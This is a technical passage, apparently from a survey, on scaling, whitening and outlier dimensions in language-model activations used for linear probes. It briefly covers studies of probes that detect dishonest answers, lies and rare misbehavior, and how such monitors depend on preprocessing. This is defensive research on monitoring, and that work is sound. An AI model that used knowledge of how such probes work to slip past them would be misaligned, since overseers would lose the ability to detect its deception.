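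These results are weaker evidence about linear probes than their size suggests. Sajjad and colleagues expect unequal variances to harm a linear classifier more than their BiLSTM, but they don't report a linear classifier's accuracy. A linear probe's training objective is convex, so a solver can reach the optimum from any starting point, which is not true of a BiLSTM. Averaging over contexts also removes what an activation encodes about its own sentence. The BiLSTM has to reconstruct that information from the word vectors, which may be why all layers score about the same after standardization.

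### A null result from random forests

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these findings, because its classifier's AUROC was virtually identical with and without standardization at every layer. The classifier predicted whether a language model would answer a factual question correctly, using the model's activations at the first token of the answer. The questions came from TriviaQA, which is open-ended, and MMLU, which is multiple-choice. Across six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.58 to 0.74 on MMLU.

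Liu and colleagues conclude that their classifier is robust to the size of the activations. This follows from their choice of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly compares one dimension with a threshold. Standardizing a dimension moves its threshold along with its values, so the same examples stay on each side. In the toy data from the first section, a threshold of 105 in dimension 1 separates 110 from 90 and 100. After standardization, a threshold of 0.61 separates 1.22 from −1.22 and 0.

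A random forest would therefore give the same predictions on raw and standardized activations for any model and layer, apart from rounding and random variation between runs. The result is not evidence that standardization is unimportant for linear probes, and it doesn't conflict with the gains in GPT-2 and XLNet.

The two studies also used different models, whose layers may differ in variance, but the disagreement can be explained without this difference. Across the models and layers that Sajjad and colleagues tested, the effect of standardization on QNLI ranged from −2 to +17 points. They linked the gains to layer variance only by comparing plots, not by changing a layer's variance with everything else fixed. An L2 penalty is an unlikely cause, because a random forest has none and the BiLSTM's listed settings include only dropout. Neither study compared several classifiers on both raw and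 standardized activations.

A more informative experiment would fit a linear probe to raw and standardized activations from the same layers of current language models, tune the L2 penalty separately for each, and run both fits to convergence. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) did this for EEG encoders. Among these language-model studies, Gao and colleagues came closest. They tuned the penalty, but only on standardized inputs.

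### Whitened sentence embeddings

The evidence on whitening comes from a linear classifier. Forooghi and colleagues took sentence embeddings (one vector per sentence) from eight models and whitened them in five ways. They then trained a classifier with no hidden layers on seven datasets, including film reviews (MR), product reviews (CR), questions labelled by type (TREC) and pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases (MRPC).

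The next table shows accuracy averaged over the seven datasets. SBERT, SimCSE and the two AnglE models are language models fine-tuned to produce better sentence embeddings. The averages were calculated from the accuracies on the individual datasets, and a few differ by up to 0.15 points from those Forooghi and colleagues report.

| Model | Dimensions | Raw | Whitened | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
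| BERT | 768 | 79.5 | 76.2 | −3.3 |
| SBERT | 768 | 81.7 | 77.6 | −4.1 |
| SimCSE | 768 | 80.1 | 76.7 | −3.4 |
| AnglE-BERT | 768 | 79.5 | 77.0 | −2.5 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 1,536 | 84.4 | 77.3 | −7.2 |
| AnglE-LLaMA | 4,096 | 84.4 | 70.6 | −13.8 |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.6 | 66.3 | −15.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4,096 | 81.4 | 66.4 | −15.0 |

Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset that Forooghi and colleagues tested. The largest loss was on product reviews, where LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90.36% to 60.80%. They say that whitening lowers accuracy for all models and datasets "without exception", but AnglE-BERT's accuracy on TREC rose from 82.66% to 82.80%.

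Whitening also reverses the ranking of the models. LLaMA scores 2.1 points higher than BERT on raw embeddings but 9.9 points lower on whitened ones. Someone who compared them only on whitened embeddings would conclude that the larger model encodes less about these sentences.

### Do too few examples explain the loss?

The losses could be due to having too few examples per dimension, which makes the covariance estimate poor. Forooghi and colleagues note that the loss grows with the number of dimensions, but they don't examine the number of examples. Their published results allow a partial test of this explanation because the seven datasets differ in size.

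Each cell in the next table gives the number of examples per dimension, followed by the loss of accuracy in points. The counts include all of a dataset's examples, so the true number per dimension is smaller if the covariance was computed from the training examples alone.

| Dataset | Examples | BERT | OpenAI embedding model | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10,664 | 13.9: 2.2 | 6.9: 5.0 | 2.6: 11.2 |
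| MPQA | 10,608 | 13.8: 2.2 | 6.9: 4.5 | 2.6: 10.5 |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | 13.0: 2.0 | 6.5: 3.4 | 2.4: 9.9 |
| SST-F | 8,544 | 11.1: 4.3 | 5.6: 10.8 | 2.1: 11.6 |
| TREC | 5,956 | 7.8: 3.0 | 3.9: 7.4 | 1.5: 29.5 |
| CR | 3,777 | 4.9: 4.0 | 2.5: 9.9 | 0.9: 29.6 |
| MRPC | 1,513 | 2.0: 5.2 | 1.0: 9.2 | 0.4: 5.1 |

The losses mostly grow as the number of examples per dimension falls. They are about 2 points at 13 or 14 examples per dimension, 3 to 5 points at 6.5 to 7, and roughly 10 points at 2.5, both for the OpenAI model on CR and for LLaMA on MR, MPQA and SUBJ. LLaMA loses almost 30 points on TREC and CR, where it has about one example per dimension. BERT loses only 3 to 4 points on the same two datasets, so the tasks themselves are not unusually sensitive to whitening.

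LLaMA's smallest loss is on MRPC, even though it has the fewest examples per dimension there. Its accuracy on MRPC had little room to fall, because about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases and a classifier can reach roughly 67% by always giving that answer. LLaMA drops from 72.0% on raw embeddings to 66.8% after whitening, and the other seven models also end up between 65% and 69%.

On SST-F, which sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment, the OpenAI model has 5.6 examples per dimension and loses 10.8 points of accuracy, more than twice its loss on MR. The number of examples per dimension probably explains much of the loss but not all of it, because having five classes leaves fewer examples in each, and neighboring grades are hard to tell apart.

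The published results can't show whether a poor covariance estimate caused LLaMA's drop in accuracy, because the models with more dimensions also differ in other ways, such as their training data. A direct test would be to whiten one model's embeddings using covariances estimated from samples of different sizes, while keeping the classifier's training set fixed. Whitening doesn't need labels, so these samples could include millions of unlabeled sentences. If LLaMA's accuracy recovered with larger samples, the poor estimate would have been the cause.

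Shrinkage would be another test, but Forooghi and colleagues don't seem to have used it. Neither their equations nor their algorithm adds a constant before dividing by the square roots of the eigenvalues. For LLaMA on CR and MRPC, the examples are fewer than the dimensions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. A computer may still return one, because rounding errors turn eigenvalues of zero into tiny nonzero numbers. Dividing by the square roots of these numbers would greatly amplify noise.

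They also don't say whether they computed the covariance from the training examples alone or also from the test examples. Wadia and colleagues found that including the test examples reduces a classifier to chance when the combined set has no more examples than dimensions. CR has 3,777 examples and AnglE-LLaMA's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, but AnglE-LLaMA still reaches 72.3% on CR after whitening. The whitened embeddings therefore probably kept some information about the reviews.

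A poor covariance estimate can't be the whole explanation, even for BERT. When there are more examples than dimensions and the classes overlap, a converged, unpenalized logistic probe makes the same predictions after whitening with any invertible matrix, however badly estimated. BERT's loss of 2 points on MR therefore suggests that the classifier stopped before reaching its optimum or was trained with a penalty. On raw embeddings, early stopping and a penalty would both favor the high-variance directions, which may carry more of the relevant information.

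Forooghi and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusion with logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests, but they do not give the accuracies. Unlike standardization, whitening can change a random forest's predictions, because it mixes the dimensions and so changes the splits each tree can make.

The results were different for predicting how similar people rate two sentences from the cosine between their embeddings. Whitening improved BERT and LLaMA but made the OpenAI model and the AnglE models worse. A cosine has no weights that could correct for the data's covariance, so whitening can supply a correction that a trained classifier would learn anyway. Good results on similarity tasks are therefore no reason to whiten before fitting a probe.

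Whitening also raised the IsoScore of LLaMA 2's embeddings, a measure of how evenly variance is spread over all directions, from nearly 0 to nearly 1, but average accuracy fell by 15 points. An even spread of variance therefore does not indicate that a linear classifier will do well.

### What recent probe studies do

Theodoridis and colleagues write that most earlier studies trained linear probes on raw activations. Recent practice varies; Tsatsos, for example, standardized the inputs and used scikit-learn's default penalty of C = 1 to detect harmful requests.

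Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used the same penalty but list no scaling step among their linear probe's settings. Motivated partly by earlier work on deception probes (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), they tested whether a probe can detect rare misbehavior after training on only a few examples of it. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, using as few as one positive example and up to 1,750 negative ones.

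Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested a cosine probe, which scores an activation by its cosine similarity to the mean of the positive examples minus its cosine similarity to the mean of the negative examples. This is a linear probe on activations scaled to unit length. Its weight vector is the positive class mean minus the negative class mean, after each mean is scaled to unit length.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and projected them to 256 dimensions, so that even probes with few parameters could use them.

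In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) standardized the activations of five language models and then whitened them with regularized ZCA. Next, they learned maps from each model's activations into a shared space, where a single probe can serve all the models.

The table lists these choices and the reasons researchers gave for them. It covers only a small selection of studies, so it can't show how common each choice is.

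| Study | Preparation | Classifier and penalty | Stated reason for the preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theodoridis and colleagues | standardized | linear, AdamW with default settings | variances differ between layers |
| Gao and colleagues | standardized | logistic regression, tuned L2 penalty | a few high-variance dimensions could dominate the choice of penalty |
| Liu and colleagues | standardized | random forest, no L2 penalty | scales may differ because parameter norms do |
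| Kim and colleagues | standardized, then whitened | linear probe in a shared space | scale and covariance differ between models |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim, linear probe | no scaling listed | logistic regression, L2 penalty with C = 1 | none |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim, cosine probe | unit-norm | difference of cosines, no penalty | none |
| Goyal and colleagues | averaged and projected, no scaling described | small neural network | none for scaling |

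The stated reasons for preprocessing activations concern how well the fitting works or whether layers and models are comparable. None is a measured gain in a linear probe's accuracy. The reasons are still sensible, because standardization makes a fixed penalty or learning rate have roughly the same effect in every layer.

The scale of the activations matters most when a researcher can't tune the penalty, because the effective strength of a fixed penalty depends on that scale. Tyagi and Heimersheim set aside no validation data for their main results, because someone with only a handful of positive examples can't spare any. They left the penalty at its default (C = 1) for Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples. If they used raw activations, differences in scale could explain some of this trend. Repeating the comparison on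 standardized activations would test this.

Their solver, scikit-learn's liblinear, also penalizes the intercept, so subtracting the mean could change the probe even without any rescaling.

### Where the means and standard deviations come from

Researchers should compute the means and standard deviations from training data and then apply them unchanged to every other example. Theodoridis and colleagues do this separately for each model, layer, visual concept and distance between the camera and the object. One reason to use only training data is to keep information about the held-out data from leaking into the preprocessing. Such leakage is usually small for standardization, which estimates only two numbers per dimension, but it can be severe for whitening, as experiments by Wadia and colleagues showed.

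A second reason is that the test set may contain a different share of positive examples than the training set. Suppose one dimension has a mean of 0 in negative examples and 2 in positive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If half of the training examples are positive, the overall training mean is 1, and the best boundary is at a standardized value of 0. This boundary flags 84% of positive examples and 16% of negative ones.

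If only 10% of the test examples are positive, the mean of the test set is 0.2. Standardizing the test set with its own statistics then maps a raw value of 0.2, instead of 1, to 0, and the probe flags 42% of the negative examples. If the test set contained only negative examples, the probe would flag half of them.

In this example, the AUROC would stay the same because all examples move together and keep their order. With several dimensions, new standard deviations also change the relative weights in raw coordinates, so the ranking can change. A monitor that must judge one response at a time has no test set to compute statistics from.

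The statistics can also come from a separate unlabeled dataset. Liu and colleagues used TriviaQA and MMLU questions that they didn't need for training or testing, which kept the distribution similar without sharing information between examples. Sajjad and colleagues computed theirs from Wikipedia text instead of the GLUE sentences. Statistics from general text may fit the task less well. For example, a dimension that hardly varies in general text may vary a lot between harmful and harmless requests. Dividing by its small standard deviation would then give it a large influence on a penalized probe.

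When a probe is applied to a new kind of text, recomputing the mean on that text can help if all the activations have shifted by the same amount. But the mean can also move because more of the examples are positive, and then recomputing it introduces an error. A researcher needs at least a few labeled examples from the new text to distinguish the two cases.

### Standardizing each model separately

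Researchers who compare probes across models usually standardize each model's activations with that model's own statistics. This removes differences in each dimension's mean and scale, which Sadeghi and Becker found can be enormous in Llama and Gemma models. The same L2 penalty then has a similar strength in each model.

Even after standardization, dimension 7 of one model is unrelated to dimension 7 of another, and the correlations between dimensions still differ. The weights of a probe trained on one model therefore can't be used directly on the other.

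Whitening removes the correlations too. If the activations of two models have the same number of dimensions and are related by an invertible affine map, the whitened activations satisfy x₂ = Qx₁ for some matrix Q. Both have the identity matrix as their covariance, so

I = QIQᵀ = QQᵀ,

which means that Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Whitening each model separately thus reduces the problem of matching them to finding Q. Real models are related only approximately, and Kim and colleagues also regularize the whitening and match models with different numbers of dimensions, so they learn more general maps.

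Kim and colleagues' results show that separate normalization can preserve the information a probe uses. They fitted one probe per behavior, such as refusal or sycophancy, to the combined activations of four models. Over nine behaviors, these shared probes had an average AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes fitted to each model separately. On a fifth model, OLMo, which they connected later without changing the probes, the average was 0.959. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whitening, because the learned maps may have compensated for any harm it did. Kim and colleagues also preselected models whose activations they could match well.

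Standardizing each model's activations separately can make average probe scores useless for comparing how often models do something. If a researcher standardizes a model's activations over the same responses that the probe will score, their mean becomes zero in every dimension, so the probe's average score is w·0 + b = b for every model. A model that lies in 40% of its responses then gets the same average score as one that lies in 10%.

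Computing each model's statistics on a common set of neutral text and keeping them fixed allows the average score on other text to differ between models. Kim and colleagues do this with a general collection of text and code. Differences in these scores are meaningful only if the models process the neutral text in similar ways, because any difference in their activations on that text becomes part of the baseline.

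## Outlier dimensions, vector length and reading before or after LayerNorm

In many language models, a few dimensions of the residual stream have values tens or thousands of times larger than the rest. Their effect on a probe depends on whether the large values are constant, variable or rare, and on whether the researcher records the activations before or after the model's own normalization layers.

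### How large the outliers are

*Model Internal Sleuthing*, a survey of 25 models, found activation values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also counted how many principal components (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in order of variance) together account for 90% of the variance.

| Model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
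| BERT-Base | 768 | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction has at least 90% of the variance, while Llama-3.1-8B needs 2,051 directions.

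Tokenization may explain part of this difference. Extreme values often occur on the first token of a text. The tokenizers of BERT, Llama and Gemma insert a special token there, but those of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen by default do not, so the extreme values fall on the first word. A few such words can give one dimension more variance than all the others combined. If a dimension is zero on 99% of words and 8,000 on the other 1%, its variance is about 630,000. The other 1,535 dimensions of Qwen2.5-1.5B would have a combined variance of about 38,000 if each had a standard deviation of 5.

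A linear probe can still use the directions that share the remaining variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* fitted least-squares probes with an L2 penalty to detect a word's inflection. Averaged over the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, they correctly identified 97% of plurals and 94% of past-tense forms. This is consistent with the algebra of penalized least squares. At least if the dimensions are uncorrelated, each weight shrinks according to the variance of its own dimension, so a huge outlier in another dimension doesn't affect it. The probes were also solved exactly, without gradient descent, which the outlier could have slowed.

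### What outlier dimensions encode

Deleting the outlier dimensions would be the simplest remedy, but they can contain information that a probe needs.

Some outlier dimensions encode position. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found one dimension in BERT that had the lowest value in 96.6% of vectors. When they fitted linear probes to predict a token's position, this dimension contributed more to the predictions than the average dimension. They also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's place in the text. Only the version with positional embeddings developed outliers. However, the version without positional embeddings also learned very little about language, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 354 instead of 4.3, so its lack of outliers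 could have another cause.

Other outlier dimensions vary with how common a token is. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports that the size of the outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with the token's frequency in the training text. If common words appear more often in one class's examples, a probe could use such a dimension to separate the classes without detecting the intended property.

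To test for task information in the single dimension of highest variance, Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned models on classification tasks and then classified with a threshold on that dimension. In GPT-2, this reduced performance by only about 3% on most tasks. In BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Pythia-70M, one dimension was not enough for most tasks. Fine-tuning may have put the information in that dimension, so these results don't establish how much a probe would lose on a model without fine-tuning.

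Experiments that delete outlier dimensions appear to conflict. *BERT Busters* set the LayerNorm gains and shifts of two outlier dimensions to zero in every layer of a fine-tuned BERT. The model's score fell by 27.9 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and by 44.1 on the sentence-similarity task STS-B. Deleting random pairs of other dimensions had almost no effect. Puccetti and colleagues replicated the damage over five fine-tuning runs, where MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. But Luo and colleagues set outlier dimensions to zero in the model's output vectors and found no loss on three supervised tasks.

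Deleting a dimension inside every layer changes the input of all later layers, so a network trained with the outliers no longer works properly. BERT recovered when the deletion came before fine-tuning, losing only 1.4 points on MNLI and 1.6 on STS-B. Dropping a dimension from recorded activations leaves the network intact, so the experiment by Luo and colleagues is the closer comparison to probing. Rescaling the dimension is still safer than dropping it, because the probe can use whatever the dimension encodes.

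### Cosine similarity and standardization

Outliers do more harm to measures with fixed weights, such as cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In a late layer of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity. In the final layer, the dominant dimension had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Similarities computed without that dimension explained 2.8% of the variance in the original ones.

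Setting these dimensions to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' word predictions. The original similarities therefore depended mostly on dimensions that had little effect on the output.

Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the similarities with human ratings of word pairs. Standardization worked best of four remedies and improved the correlation in every layer except BERT's early ones. Centering alone also helped in most models, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still dominated because their variance was so high. These findings partly conflict with those of Sajjad and colleagues, who found that standardization reduced agreement with human ratings in RoBERTa's last two layers. Both results matter for a cosine probe or a plain mean difference, but they have little bearing on a trained probe, whose weights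 can compensate for scale.

### Constant, variable and rare outliers

An outlier dimension can have a large constant offset, a large variance, or extreme values on a few tokens. The table gives an example of each, written as the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. In the last row, the dimension has ordinary values on 99% of tokens and is 8,000 on the other 1%.

| Outlier | Raw | Centered | Standardized |
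|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 180 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 |
| Large variance | 0 ± 100 | 0 ± 100 | 0 ± 1 |
| Rare extremes: ordinary tokens | 0 ± 1 | −80 ± 1 | −0.1 ± 0.001 |
| Rare extremes: other tokens | 8,000 | 7,920 | 9.9 |

A dimension in a real model can need both centering and scaling, as in XLNet, where the dominant dimension had a mean far from zero and a large variance.

Standardization works badly when a dimension has rare extreme values. In the example, the extreme tokens raise the standard deviation from 1 to 796, and dividing by it leaves almost no variation among ordinary tokens. To use that variation, a probe would need a weight 796 times as large, with an L2 penalty about 630,000 times as high. A dimension that encodes the probed property on ordinary tokens could therefore contribute almost nothing to a penalized probe because 1% of the tokens are extreme.

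The cleanest remedy is to leave the extreme tokens out when computing the statistics and when fitting the probe. An alternative is to subtract the median and divide by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), which a few extreme values hardly affect. This is still an affine map, but the extreme tokens keep values in the thousands, so they can dominate the fit if they are among the training examples.

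*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that such extreme values can be thousands of times the median, occur mostly on the first token, and stay nearly constant after the first few layers. Researchers disagree about whether these values serve a function or are a side effect of the architecture.

The pattern varies between models, so researchers need to check it before choosing a remedy. In Vemula's own standard 290-million-parameter transformer, the dominant dimension was about as large on the first token as on all tokens (a ratio of 1.01), and its average size was 28.3 times that of the median dimension. In a second version, which also normalized vectors inside the attention layers, it was 6.8 times that of the median dimension. The two versions predicted text about equally well.

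Averaging activations over a whole prompt can also make a dimension encode the prompt's length. If a dimension is 8,000 on the first token and near zero on the others, its average is about 160 in a prompt of 50 tokens and 80 in a prompt of 100. A probe can exploit this if, for example, harmful prompts in the dataset are shorter than harmless ones. Standardizing the averages doesn't help, because it preserves their relation to prompt length. Leaving the first token out of the average solves the problem. So does averaging over only the last few tokens, which is what Tsatsos did.

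### LayerNorm and RMSNorm as rescaling

The model's own normalization layers also change the effect of outliers. For a token's vector h with d entries, LayerNorm computes

yⱼ = gⱼ(hⱼ − m) / s + βⱼ, where m = (1/d) Σⱼ hⱼ and s² = (1/d) Σⱼ (hⱼ − m)².

The gains gⱼ and shifts βⱼ are learned and are the same for every token. RMSNorm computes

yⱼ = gⱼhⱼ / r, where r² = (1/d) Σⱼ hⱼ².

In practice, both add a small constant to s² or r² to avoid dividing by zero.

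Since r is ‖h‖/√d, the output of RMSNorm before the gains is

h / r = √d · h / ‖h‖.

This is unit-norm rescaling multiplied by √d. With 4,096 dimensions, every vector ends up with length 64.

LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's own average from each entry, giving h̃. It then divides by s = ‖h̃‖/√d, so the output before the gains is √d · h̃/‖h̃‖. The two layers therefore do the same thing to any vector whose entries already average zero.

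Subtracting the average has a consequence for whitening. The entries of h̃ sum to zero for every token, so after the gains and shifts

Σⱼ (yⱼ − βⱼ) / gⱼ = 0,

provided that no gain is zero. One direction in the output never varies. The covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, however many examples the researcher collects, and whitening needs an added constant or has to skip that direction. Unpenalized least squares then has many optimal weight vectors, but they all give the same scores, because new tokens satisfy the same equation. RMSNorm doesn't create such a direction.

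### Reading before or after the norm

Where a researcher can read activations depends on the architecture. In BERT, LayerNorm is the last operation in each layer, so a layer's recorded output already includes LayerNorm's learned gains and shifts. *BERT Busters* traces BERT's outlier dimensions to unusually large values of these parameters. In GPT-2, LayerNorm comes before each attention or feed-forward block. The block receives the normalized vector, but the residual stream continues unnormalized. A researcher can record the residual stream, the normalized vector before the gains and shifts, or the vector after them.

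For a standardized probe, the last two give the same input. Write u for the vector after the division, so that yⱼ = gⱼuⱼ + βⱼ. The mean of yⱼ over the dataset is gⱼ times the mean of uⱼ, plus βⱼ, and its standard deviation is |gⱼ| times that of uⱼ. Therefore

(yⱼ − mean of yⱼ) / (SD of yⱼ) = ± (uⱼ − mean of uⱼ) / (SD of uⱼ),

with a minus sign only if the gain is negative. The probe can reverse the sign of that weight at no cost, since the L2 penalty depends only on its square. Standardization therefore removes exactly those outliers that the gains and shifts create.

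A penalized probe on raw inputs depends on the gains. A weight of w/gⱼ on yⱼ has the same effect as a weight of w on uⱼ, but its penalty is λw²/gⱼ² instead of λw². A gain of 0.1 therefore multiplies the penalty by 100, and a gain of 10 divides it by 100. This could help if the model amplifies the dimensions that matter for the probed property. But training sets the gains for the model's own predictions, so they may not suit a probe.

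Moving from the residual stream to the normalized vector is a bigger change, because LayerNorm divides each vector by a number that differs from token to token. This can change the predictions of any probe, including one fitted on standardized activations.

### How an outlier shrinks the signal

Suppose two tokens have the same signal of 1 in one dimension, but an outlier in another dimension is 100 on the first token and 200 on the second. Unit-norm rescaling turns (100, 1) into (0.99995, 0.0100) and (200, 1) into (0.99999, 0.0050), so the signal is now twice as large on the first token as on the second. A third token with the vector (200, 2) becomes identical to the first, so no probe can tell that its signal was twice as strong.

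The effect is smaller in a realistic number of dimensions but doesn't disappear. If a vector has about 4,096 other entries with a typical size of 1, its length is about 119 with the outlier at 100 and 210 with the outlier at 200. RMSNorm without gains then turns the signal of 1 into 0.54 on the first token and 0.30 on the second. Without the outlier, the signal would stay at about 1.

A constant outlier would do less harm, because it would shrink the signal by the same factor on every token. With a variable outlier, standardizing before rescaling helps, because the outlier dimension then contributes no more to the squared length, on average, than any other dimension.

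### Raw vectors, unit vectors and lengths

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much vector length varies and whether length encodes the property. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) fitted linear probes to raw activations, to activations rescaled to unit length, and to length alone. The probes predicted the truth of answers (TruthfulQA), the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and the toxicity of online comments (CivilComments).

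Each accuracy cell gives percentages for raw vectors, unit vectors and lengths, in that order. The second column gives the standard deviation of the vector length as a share of its mean. These lengths were measured three quarters of the way through the model, on the last token of prompts from ten text collections. All the models are instruction-tuned except the one marked as base.

| Model | Spread of length | TruthfulQA | SST-2 | CivilComments | IMDB |
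|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.0% | 73.6 / 74.0 / 56.2 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 51.0 | 78.6 / 78.4 / 48.1 | 83.6 / 83.8 / 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 8.8% | 80.4 / 80.6 / 51.5 | 92.8 / 93.0 / 49.7 | 84.0 / 84.0 / 56.8 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 81.6 / 81.1 / 53.8 | 92.5 / 92.4 / 53.4 | 84.0 / 83.9 / 53.1 | 88.5 / 88.4 / 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8% | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5 | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2 | 83.9 / 84.5 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 52.4 |
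| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.7% | 66.2 / 66.5 / 56.1 | 87.5 / 87.5 / 52.9 | 76.1 / 76.5 / 54.6 | 79.5 / 79.9 / 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2% | 70.1 / 70.1 / 57.9 | 91.5 / 91.4 / 51.0 | 80.6 / 80.2 / 52.9 | 87.3 / 86.9 / 53.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7 | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8 | 65.9 / 65.0 / 46.6 | 75.4 / 74.5 / 51.1 |

Rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and by less than 0.1 on average over the 28 comparisons. Length alone gave 45% to 58% accuracy, close to chance. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the models encode these properties mainly in the direction of the activations.

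This is a weak test for Llama and Qwen if the probes read the last token. Vector lengths at that token differ by only 6% to 9%, so rescaling is close to dividing by a constant. Gemma provides a stronger test because its lengths vary by 82% on CivilComments, yet rescaling lowered performance on that dataset by only 0.9 points. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the larger variation to Gemma's placement of normalization layers.

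Gemma's accuracy is also 13 to 24 points below that of the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B on every dataset. Differences in vector length can't explain this, since probes trained on unit vectors are no more accurate. A few dominant dimensions might explain it, because rescaling a whole vector leaves its dimensions as unequal as before. The comparison doesn't include a probe trained on standardized activations, which would have tested this.

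The probe on length can only put a threshold on a single number, so it would miss a property that makes vectors either unusually short or unusually long. Length can also encode other properties. In Llama and Qwen, for example, it often identifies the first token.

RMSNorm without gains rescales each vector to unit norm and multiplies it by √d, so the same results suggest that a probe for these properties would probably do about equally well before and after the division in RMSNorm. The factor of √d still changes the strength of the penalty. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the penalty at the same λ is 4,096 times as strong on unit vectors as on the output of RMSNorm.

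### Length and depth

Aparin and Gaintseva report that vector length also increases with depth in their models, as one would expect from a running sum of layer outputs. If every layer added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the squared length would grow in proportion to the number of layers. It would grow faster if the added vectors pointed in similar directions.

A fixed L2 penalty becomes weaker in later layers as activation vectors get longer, because the penalty for the same scores falls with the square of the activations' scale. If vectors grew 5% per layer, they would be 4.8 times longer after 32 layers, and the penalty would be 23 times weaker.

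A plot of probe accuracy by layer at one fixed λ therefore compares different kinds of probe. In early layers, the strong penalty keeps the probe close to the mean difference, while in later layers the probe can correct for the covariance or, with few examples, overfit. An increase or decrease in accuracy with depth may then come from the weaker penalty rather than from a change in the representation.

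Tuning λ separately for each layer or standardizing each layer solves this. Dividing all the activations in a layer by one number, such as their root mean square length, also makes the penalty comparable across layers, and it preserves the relative scale of the dimensions and the direction of the mean difference.

The first token can also distort the root mean square length used to rescale activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of activation length is 7.2% of the mean on the last token of a prompt, but 478.8% over all prompt tokens. This could happen if one token in 100 had an activation about 94 times as long as the others. The root mean square length over all tokens would then be more than nine times the length of an ordinary activation. Dividing by it would make ordinary activations nine times too small, so a fixed penalty would be almost 90 times too strong for a probe fitted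 to them.

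## Probes trained without labels, where centering decides what is found

Centering changes little for most labelled probes, but without labels it can determine which feature a probe finds. The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even when people can't supply reliable labels.

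### The CCS loss

For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS builds two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". Exactly one of them is true. The activations at the last token of the two texts are x⁺ and x⁻, and a linear probe with weights w and offset b turns each into a probability p of being true, as logistic regression does. The loss for one pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

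The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, confidence, rules out the trivial solution in which both are 0.5. Gradient descent minimizes the average loss over all pairs without using truth labels.

The trained probe answers "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues report whichever reading is more accurate on the test set. Over five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

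### Centering the two answers separately

Suppose dimension 1 encodes the appended word (5 for "yes", −5 for "no") and dimension 2 encodes truth (1 for true, −1 for false). If the right answer to a question is "yes", then x⁺ = (5, 1) and x⁻ = (−5, −1). If the right answer is "no", then x⁺ = (5, −1) and x⁻ = (−5, 1).

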